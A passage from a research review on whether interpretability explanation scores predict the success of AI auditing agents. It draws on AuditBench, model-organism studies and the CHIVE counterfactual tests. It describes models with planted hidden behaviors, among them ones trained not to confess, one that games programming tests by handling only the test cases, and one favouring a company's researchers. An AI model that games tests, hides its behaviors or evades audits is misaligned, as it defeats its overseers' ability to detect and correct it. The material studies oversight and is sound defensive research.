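Scoring an explanation by detection costs less than a cent, while estimating a recovery rate takes hundreds of audits. If higher explanation scores reliably led to better audits, researchers could track progress with the scores and run audits only as an occasional check. But an explanation that predicts when a feature activates may not describe how the feature affects the model's behavior. Even an accurate description may not help anyone judge the model, and an auditing agent may fail to use information that would help. Separate studies have tested each of these possible failures.

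### From activations to effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an early test, Huang and colleagues examined explanations GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on text that fits the explanation and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron.

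Only 64 percent of the words that fit an explanation activated its neuron, and 50 percent of the text that activated a neuron fit its explanation. One neuron, explained as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. These rates give an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but every simulation score in the sample was at least 0.8, and so narrow a range makes a correlation hard to detect.

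The researchers also tested whether the neurons control what their explanations mention. Suppose the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model should continue with 2024. They run the model on this prompt but give some of its neurons the activations they had when the prompt's year was 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001.

In tasks such as putting verbs into the past tense and recalling capitals, changing neurons picked using GPT-4's explanations altered the answer about as often as changing randomly picked ones. Only neurons explained as responding to numbers, which were tested on tasks such as converting miles to kilometers, did better than random. Neurons picked by directly measuring which ones activate on the relevant words did far better still. The activations therefore contained information about what the neurons do that the explanations left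 out. The test was also hard for explanations of single neurons, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron altered the answer.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions of inputs with descriptions of effects in newer models, for both neurons and SAE features. The usual method writes a description from the passages that activate a feature most. They added two methods that start from the output. One converts the feature's direction into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, which takes a single matrix multiplication, and describes the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The other amplifies the feature and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

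Each description then faced two tests:

- In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation.
- In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote, then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

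Descriptions based on activating passages generally did better on the input test, and those based on the output did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Choi and colleagues had sampled many candidate explanations for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. Their explanations beat every other method on the input test, but the output-based methods still described the neurons' effects better. The extra work of sampling and selecting had gone into describing what activates the neurons, which is what the simulation score measures.

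Some features need two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate them and one of their effect on the model's output. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war, which suggests that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 percent the output description gave a broader concept, and for 13 percent they had no clear relation. Explainers given both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

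Descriptions of effects also helped researchers activate "dead" features, which had never activated on the text researchers had recorded. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the output-based descriptions and tokens. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features tested in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9 percent of those in its neuron layers. This could matter for audits because a feature tied to a rare trigger may look dead on ordinary text.

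The FADE evaluation by Puri and colleagues, the source of the purity score, includes a measure of effects called faithfulness. The researchers multiply a feature's activation by several factors while the model writes, and a language model judges how often the described concept appears:

faithfulness = (highest share of texts with the concept − share with the feature off) / (1 − share with the feature off)

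If the concept appears in 10 percent of texts with the feature off and in 40 percent at the most effective setting, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Negative results count as 0. Because the formula takes the highest of several noisy shares, a feature with no effect can still score slightly above 0.

FADE also measures clarity, which is whether sentences written from a description activate the feature more than ordinary text does. An auditor needs a clear description to write test prompts from it. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". That description did well on recorded passages but was too vague for writing new sentences that activate the feature.

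The 10 percent of Choi and colleagues' explanations with the highest simulation scores were only marginally clearer than the rest. Puri and colleagues' descriptions were slightly less clear but had much higher purity. They also scored much higher on responsiveness, which measures whether passages that express the concept activate the feature more than passages that do not. Puri and colleagues attribute the difference to Choi and colleagues' explainer, which was trained on explanations selected by simulation score.

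### Hypotheses that experts liked and readers could not use

A correct description of a feature might still not help anyone understand a model's behavior. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people whether descriptions seemed helpful and then tested whether they helped.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. To see how its play changed during training, they ran transcripts of the games through a different model, Google's Gemma 3, and recorded which SAE features activated on the agent's text. They used features that became more or less active over training to form hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly talks like an emperor. A language model explained the features, filtered out uninteresting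 ones and grouped the rest into "meta-features". They also had language models summarize the transcripts and propose hypotheses from the summaries, as an alternative to using SAEs.

Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples. Separately, three language-model judges read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later. The judges did this with and without each hypothesis, which passed if it significantly raised their accuracy.

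| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Rated clear by experts | Passed the prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript summaries | 90 percent | 86 percent | 3 of 14 (21 percent) |
| SAE meta-features | 85 percent | 83 percent | 26 of 29 (90 percent) |
| Single SAE features | 63 percent | 72 percent | 9 of 20 (45 percent) |

The hypotheses that experts liked best did worst on the prediction test. This is partly due to the test, since the summaries tended to describe strategy over a whole game, which is hard to recognize in a 250-token excerpt.

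The 90 percent for meta-features may be too high for a different reason, the way the excerpts were chosen. When the hypothesis was that a behavior increased during training, the late excerpt came from passages where the features for that behavior activated strongly, while the early excerpt was random. A judge who read the hypothesis could pick the excerpt that showed the behavior and be right even if the behavior had not changed. When Yan and colleagues drew both excerpts at random, the average improvement for single features fell only from 8 to 7 points, but they do not report this comparison for meta-features.

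Thirty-two volunteers then did the task, with 12 hypotheses from SAEs and 6 from summaries. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into spheres of influence | SAE | 100 percent | +52 points |
| Focuses on attacking Germany | Summary | 89 percent | +41 points |
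| Plays an emperor | SAE | 83 percent | +35 points |
| Negotiates in foreign languages | SAE | 20 percent | −28 points |
| Struggles less with submitting orders | Summary | 0 percent | −48 points |

Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised accuracy, as did one of the 6 from summaries. The average change was +9 points for SAE hypotheses and −17 for those from summaries. The figures for individual hypotheses are very uncertain, because the 277 responses amount to at most about 15 for each of the 18. Still, more than half of the hypotheses made people less accurate. A hypothesis about foreign languages had raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 points, but several of the pairs shown to volunteers contained no foreign language.

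The experts' ratings are the more worrying result for measuring research output. A language model's scores for the meta-features predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether experts would call them helpful. An automatic score can therefore closely match expert opinion even when the experts misjudge what will help.

Some findings were useful in ways that the prediction test did not measure. The agent was rewarded for each message, so it learned to send duplicates, and this showed up in an SAE feature. While investigating, the researchers discovered that the agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, a behavior that was not rewarded and that nobody had planted.

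Yan and colleagues also added ten meta-feature hypotheses to the prompt of a model that had not trained on the game, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. With the ten games per condition they describe, their averages and standard deviations give a t-statistic of about 2.06, which is borderline evidence of an improvement. They report 2.91, which would be strong evidence but fits 20 games per condition.

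### Audit success with each tool

AuditBench tests whether tools help an agent complete an audit. Three of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues added to ordinary chat make the target model write something other than a normal reply. Text completion has it continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent reads all the results.

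| Tool added to chat | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 percent |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 percent |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 percent |
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 percent |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9 percent |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 percent |

Neither SAEs nor the logit lens (which converts a model's intermediate activations into predicted words) helped much on any type of target. Two other tools that use the model's internals did better: activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and steering toward confession. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors in the targets where internal tools worked best.

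The scaffolded tools' large gains depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of audits on the two groups of targets trained on synthetic documents. Its overall average was 58.0 percent, which implies a success rate of only about 31 percent on targets trained on conversations. A model that learned its behavior from documents may reveal it when continuing a document, so the tool suits half of the benchmark. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then trained with KTO not to confess, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

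The scaffolded tools also use a second model to write prompts, and neither those prompts nor the target's replies count toward the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. Some of the improvement from 35.5 to 58.0 percent may therefore come from extra computation. A study of labor elasticity would need to count the second model's work as input.

### Quick checks and full audits

Sheshadri and colleagues used two quick checks during development because running a full audit for every version of a tool would have been too expensive. Both are based on a fixed batch of the tool's output and involve no investigation.

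In the single-turn check, Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that runs the agent, reads all the output at once and makes ten guesses, which the judge from the full audits grades. The strong-evidence check gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the right answer and one piece of output at a time. Sonnet classifies a piece as strong evidence if it reveals the behavior or points to the right topic clearly enough for a follow-up to find the behavior. The score is the share of targets for which at least 10 percent of the pieces are strong evidence. This check is easier by design, because Sonnet has to recognize evidence for a known behavior rather than work out what the behavior is.

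Tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This gap can mislead tool developers. For example, the researchers chose the strength of honesty steering by measuring how often steered responses contained evidence of the planted behavior, while keeping the responses coherent. At that strength, steering lowered the agent's recovery rate by 13 points.

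The checks and audits are not exactly comparable because the tools did not always receive the same input. In the quick check, text completion always started from "Dear", while an agent had to come up with its own openings. The SAE check used features from a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent's version covered 50 prompts.

The SAE tool gives the agent a list of explanations for the features that were most active on the 50 prompts, after another language model has removed any that concern low-level details or do not fit a common theme. One target trained on documents criticizes proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, the list included features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. Other tools helped more. The agent succeeded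 in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

The other target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not test for the cheating. The feature's explanation already had the right topic, so a higher-scoring one would probably have made no difference.

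### Why agents missed the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues propose three causes for the gap, one of which is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on the behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably brought out in document-trained targets. In a March 2026 post on the benchmark, they add that agents often call a useful tool 5 to 10 times and then return to ordinary chat. Agents with prefilling also tended to choose openings that the target would probably have written anyway.

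A second cause is that noisy tools distract agents from approaches that work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, they used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with only chat almost never raised. Honesty steering made targets falsely confess to misbehavior, and agents followed these leads. On document-trained targets with the weaker training against confession, Petri lowered the recovery rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

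The third is that agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis, as with the programming target. This also happened with evidence in plain English. One target becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described its growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook the enthusiasm for flattery and missed the behavior.

Better explanations would address only some of these problems. They could make a list of SAE features less noisy and might make the right hypothesis easier to see. They would not make an agent call a tool more often, or think to test for cheating once it knows that programming is involved. If audits are limited by those skills, extra labor on explanations could raise every explanation score without changing the recovery rate.

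### No direct test

None of these studies measures the correlation between explanation scores and audit success. In October 2026, Chen reviewed research on evaluating explanation scores, including comparisons with functions whose correct description is known, tests on generated text, and benchmarks that use SAEs for practical tasks. The review lists no comparison of explanation scores with audit results.

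AuditBench compares an agent that has SAE explanations with one that has none, so it does not test whether better explanations improve audits. A direct test would keep the SAE, the agent and the targets fixed and change only the explanations. The agent would get the existing explanations in one condition, higher-scoring ones in another, and explanations shuffled between features in a control condition. If it did as well with the shuffled explanations as with the real ones, the scores could not be measuring anything that mattered to the audit.

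Such a test would need many behaviors, because SAEs had little effect on the average recovery rate and any difference between two sets of explanations would probably be small. It could start with targets like the one that opposes regulation, where the SAE clearly helped.

### Whether stronger agents would close the gap

AuditBench's investigator is a small model, and much more capable ones are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve, but they did not test this. Their suggestion is plausible, particularly for the underuse of tools. The same basic techniques work much better in scaffolded tools, where something other than the agent generates varied prompts. A stronger agent might generate such prompts on its own, and might also recognize what a feature about programming formats implies.

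However, a stronger agent would probably also find more behaviors through chat alone. A tool's uplift could then shrink even as the agent got better at using it, because the agent would no longer need the tool's evidence. Greater skill also doesn't help if the tool never produces the relevant evidence, which may be the problem with the hardest targets.

Evidence from 2026 does not settle the question. Treutlein and colleagues' automated auditor had the same problem with a different set of models. It flagged sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations but left the sabotage out of its overall reports. The problem is therefore not unique to AuditBench, but this result does not compare weaker and stronger agents.

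Progress has been clearer with better tools. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests two ways of comparing a target with a reference model. The first keeps only the strongest direction of the changes in the target's weights from training. The second amplifies differences between the two models' next-token predictions, which can reveal words that the target would almost never write. On AuditBench, the first method improved substantially on earlier techniques for targets trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for those trained on conversations. The second method performed as well as the first and can work without the original model, by using a reference model prompted to behave safely.

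These results do not isolate the effect of a stronger agent, because the tools also changed. A test of that effect would run weak and strong agents on the same targets, with and without the same tool, and compare how much the tool helped each agent. If the stronger agent gained more, work on tools and explanations would become more valuable as agents improved, and an elasticity measured with today's agents would be too low for later ones.

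## Whether finding planted behaviors predicts finding natural ones

A recovery rate is useful to developers only if the agents and tools that find planted behaviors also find natural ones. One reason to doubt that they do is that the rate depends heavily on how researchers planted the behavior.

### One behavior, several ways of planting it

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each AuditBench behavior through documents or conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the target not to confess. The agent's success rate, averaged over tools, was 51.3 percent on document-trained targets with the weaker method and 22.2 percent on conversation-trained targets with the stronger method (KTO).

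The tools' usefulness also varied by target group. In the easiest group, five tools that use the target's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained targets with the weaker method, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on both groups trained with KTO. Whether a developer adopted these tools would therefore depend on whether they were tested only on the easiest targets or only on the hardest.

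Some audits succeeded because the target reproduced its training data. One target praises only Anthropic researchers, and agents rarely discovered this through chat alone. But when they used scaffolded user sampling, which has the target write the user's messages, the target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the target treated people from other labs, and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. A bias absorbed from scattered examples might not produce such an obvious clue.

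The gap between groups could also arise because some training methods plant a stronger behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues did not control for this, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did in *The Model Organism Lottery* (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behavior). They planted three harmless behaviors in two models with about a billion parameters each: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behavior and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed the behavior about equally often.

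Six of the methods give a finished model extra training, which is the usual way to plant a behavior. The seventh, integrated training, changes some of the data in one stage of the model's original training and repeats that stage, so the model learns the behavior along with everything else. The researchers also used the resulting models as teachers, and a clean student model of a different design learned the behavior from a teacher's conversations.

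An auditor then tried to identify each behavior with activation oracles, which are language models that describe activations in words. The auditor used only text unrelated to the behavior.

| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 percent |
| Directly trained models with integrated training | 10.8 percent |
| All students | 16.3 percent |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9 percent |
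| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7 percent |
| Students of teachers trained on preferences between answers | 5.6 percent |

Integrated training is the closest of these methods to how a behavior would arise naturally, so its low score suggests that the usual methods make behaviors too easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data for extra training has an unnatural style that leaves a signature in the model. A student model would not inherit this signature because it learns from the teacher's ordinary answers.

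The other methods did not rank consistently. A method that made one behavior easy to find could make another behavior hard to find, and switching to the other base model sometimes changed the ranking. Generating the training data differently also changed the scores. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking behavior, and their models are far smaller than the ones developers need to audit.

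### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, propose a mechanism that would make planted behaviors unusually easy to find. Training a model on a narrow set of examples shifts its activations even on unrelated text.

To measure the shift, the researchers gave models the first few tokens of 10,000 random passages, both before and after the narrow training, and averaged the differences in activations. They then scaled up this average and added it to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One model had learned a preference for cats during training. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". Translating the difference directly into tokens produced words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

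The researchers gave these results to an agent and had it investigate 33 models with planted behaviors. With at most five prompts to each model, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The gap was proportionally larger for specific details, which the agent with the results identified for 30 percent of the models and the agent without them for 1 percent.

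Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a theme, so a model can improve its predictions on them by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they undid the shift. Let d be the direction of the average difference, scaled to length 1, h the trained model's activation at a token, and b the original model's activation at the same token. They replaced h with

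h′ = h − (h · d)d + (b · d)d

This resets the activation along d to its original value and leaves the rest unchanged. All three models tested then predicted the narrow training data less well. Two also predicted ordinary text better, which is consistent with overfitting. The third had changed so much in training that its result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. A problem caused by that kind of training may therefore lack the signal that reveals planted behaviors.

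Diluting the narrow data does not reliably solve this. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated example for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces, and that their agent usually failed when there were as many unrelated examples as training examples. Some of the models also learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data while keeping the behavior's strength the same. Accuracy with activation oracles fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four.

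### Biases that models state openly

Planted behaviors can also be easy to find because the model's output mentions them. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to answer medical questions with a bias toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively or giving Asian patients low doses. The training covered only the choice of answer. When the researchers later prompted the models to reason step by step, the models used a way of reasoning that they mostly already had.

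An AI auditor investigated 163 models that reliably showed a bias. It started with ten answers that contained the bias, could then question the model, and finally described the bias. When the auditor had no tools for examining the model's internals, its success had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how often the model's written reasoning openly relied on the bias. Some of this correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since the auditor found racial bias easiest to identify and age bias hardest. But the correlation suggests that the audits largely measured how openly the models reasoned, and a high success rate on such models would not carry over to a model whose written reasoning doesn't reveal its bias.

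Models trained only on the medical questions had almost none of the activation traces that Minder and colleagues describe, so those traces can't explain why some of the biases were easier to find than others.

Behavior is also not always harder to detect in a more realistic model. A tool that reads activations detected less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality, but more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy. Training can damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. In an earlier collection that Wang and colleagues reexamined, a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, but they make it unsafe to assume that every natural behavior is harder to find than a planted one.

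### CHIVE: behaviors that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviors that models show in ordinary use. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviors and edits the prompts to find what causes them.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

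CHIVE has four stages:

1. **Sampling:** The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screening:** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30 percent of the responses to a prompt. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question, which another model uses to detect the behavior in every later response.
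3. **Investigation:** An agent proposes possible causes and tests them with roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and the result is the change in how often the behavior occurs.
4. **Verification:** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weak investigations.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured changes as the answer key rather than the agent's explanations, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong. They take up to four claims from each investigation, each stating that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out those in between. The wide gap helps because, with 30 responses before the edit and 30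 after, chance alone can move the measured change by up to about 25 points.

The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent chose each edit as worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. An investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude usage.

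### No uplift from three tools

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. It could not run the edited prompt, since running it would have revealed the answer.

The researchers tested three tools. Activation oracles answered questions about part of the conversation. An SAE listed the most active features at chosen tokens, with an explanation of each feature. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the activation at each chosen token in free text. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, though SAEs had little effect on AuditBench overall.

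The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, with two other models also taking Opus's role. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracles | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With the SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better predictions than reading only the conversation, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, on a target that reasons before answering, or on the unfiltered set of claims.

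Karvonen and colleagues then varied how Opus used the tools, allowing 2, 5 or 10 calls and, where that applied, 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call. The change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. For short conversations, they gave Opus the NLA's description of every token so that it could not miss a useful one. They also rewrote the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced any uplift.

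This makes poor use of the tools a less likely explanation than it was on AuditBench, where agents underused even effective tools. The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, mostly toward predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

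### Outputs that rarely state a cause

The tools usually described both the behavior and the part of the prompt that an edit would change, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues examined this for the NLA, using 479 true claims about Gemma. In the outputs Opus had requested, they found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 claims (0.6 percent). Checking every token in the conversations raised this to 1.2 percent.

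Weaker clues were more common. A judge without access to the labels found at least one clue supporting the proposed cause for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. The clues alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for an agent that read only the conversation. Combining the two raised the agent's AUC by only 0.001, so the clues mostly repeated information the agent could already get from the conversation.

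The NLA's descriptions could also mislead the agent. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had not mentioned, "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default value for a different tool in the prompt. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would not matter. Without the NLA, the agent had correctly predicted the effect of changing the default.

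An NLA's training may explain why it seldom states causes. One model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards them when the result is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the text only has to identify the activation, which it can do without correctly describing what the activation does in the model. Similarly, the period neuron's explanation could predict the activations perfectly without covering their purpose. The argument is about NLAs, so it does not explain why the other tools failed.

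Another possibility is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to decide whether the square had caused the error. Giving the NLA activations from more layers and earlier tokens, and penalizing false statements, improved its results on most of the paper's tests but not on this one.

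NLAs can still reveal what a model has recognized. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to identify the period when a passage was written or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen was usually more accurate reading the NLA's descriptions than reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a tool adds less when a strong model does the auditing.

### How far the negative result reaches

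CHIVE is also a proxy. Nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of editing a prompt, because anyone who can run the target model can test the edited prompt directly. Karvonen and colleagues defend CHIVE as a checkable version of the questions that tools are meant to answer. For example, developers use tools to investigate whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested, and there may be no way to check the answer.

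*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post by the researchers, notes that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be represented more clearly in the activations. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, and the answer can be valuable even if it doesn't predict how the model would respond to an edited prompt. But the researchers note that such findings often imply a prediction. Learning that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring mainly because it suggests that the model would have respected the restriction if it hadn't thought so.

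One of the researchers adds that the test favors methods based on inputs and outputs, because every cause in it is something a person can edit in a prompt. Interpretability may help most where people can't make such edits. For example, it is hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone, so researchers can't easily compare its behavior in realistic and obviously artificial versions. Another example is an answer with a flaw that the model detects but that is too subtle for people to notice. The researcher had still thought interpretability tools could help on CHIVE, and lowered their opinion of the tools when they did not.

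CHIVE differs from an auditing game in its task as well as in the origin of the behavior. The agent in a game has to discover the behavior, while the agent in CHIVE already knows it and has to judge a possible cause. A tool could be useful for the first task and useless for the second, whether or not the behavior was planted. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an agent can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already. Running CHIVE's prediction task on AuditBench targets, with edits that add or remove the trigger, would help separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task.

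Developers have used these tools to find some natural problems. Šekrst and Geld report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian. The NLA's output led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tool contributed to discoveries like this. They asked two older Claude models to guess the causes of the behaviors in four published NLA case studies, using descriptions that left the causes out. In every case, a model's first three guesses included the published cause at least 60 percent of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, the tool may have mainly helped auditors choose among explanations they would have considered anyway.

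### What a recovery rate supports

A recovery rate applies to particular behaviors, planted in particular ways in a particular model. It does not estimate the share of natural problems the same agent would find. Successful cases like the faulty training data can't give that share either, because nobody knows how many other problems the auditors missed.

Even an average success rate over many planted behaviors depends on the mix of targets. If half of a benchmark's targets were like AuditBench's easiest group and half like its hardest, the agent would average about 37 percent. With nine easy targets for every hard one, the same agent would average about 48 percent. Neither mix is known to resemble the problems in real models. Researchers should therefore report the rate separately for each way of planting behaviors, and include targets made by integrated training or by learning from a teacher.

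A low detection rate on planted behaviors is more informative than a high one. An agent that misses behaviors planted by the usual methods is unlikely to be dependable on natural problems, unless the planting damaged the models and made them harder to audit. A high rate may occur because narrow training left traces or because the models openly stated their reasons. The uplift from a tool should be interpreted with the same caution, and is more trustworthy if it appears across several planting methods and also on natural behaviors.

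The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability π that a model has a serious problem, and that the agent would find such a problem with probability r. If the agent never raises false alarms, the probability of a problem after an audit that finds nothing is

π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)]

With π at 10 percent, an r of 51.3 percent reduces the probability to 5.1 percent, and an r of 22.2 percent reduces it to 8.0 percent. If the agent can't find any natural problems of this kind, the probability stays at 10 percent. The first two values of r come from AuditBench's tests on planted behaviors, but the developer needs the value for natural ones, which no one has measured.

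## Estimating the response to labor from an imperfect score

An experiment on agents records hours and scores, but estimating a labor elasticity requires hours and research value. Converting scores to research value requires an assumption about how they are related, and several reasonable assumptions give quite different elasticities.

### From the score's elasticity to the value's

Let L be the hours of research labor and V the research value that results, with other inputs fixed. The labor elasticity is

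ε = d ln V / d ln L

where ln is the natural logarithm. Between two points in an experiment, this becomes ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(L₂/L₁). If ten times the labor produces 2.5 times the value, the elasticity is ln 2.5 / ln 10, or 0.40.

Now suppose the experimenter sees only a score S, which depends on value through some function g, so that S = g(V). By the chain rule,

d ln S / d ln L = (d ln g / d ln V) × (d ln V / d ln L)

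The score's elasticity with respect to labor is the true elasticity multiplied by the elasticity of g, the function that converts value to score. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule to trace effects through a chain of causes. If the score rises with the square root of value, the elasticity of g is 0.5, so a true elasticity of 0.40 appears as 0.20. A true elasticity of 0.20 with a score proportional to value would give the same result, and collecting more data on hours and scores would not distinguish the two cases.

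The formula also assumes that labor affects the score only by way of value. Extra hours might raise the score in other ways, for instance by producing a longer list of guesses. Then

d ln S / d ln L = ηε + δ

where η is the elasticity of g and δ is the score's response to labor when value stays the same. If δ is 0.20, the measured elasticity will be 0.20 even if the extra labor is worthless.

### The Jones law and its measurement problems

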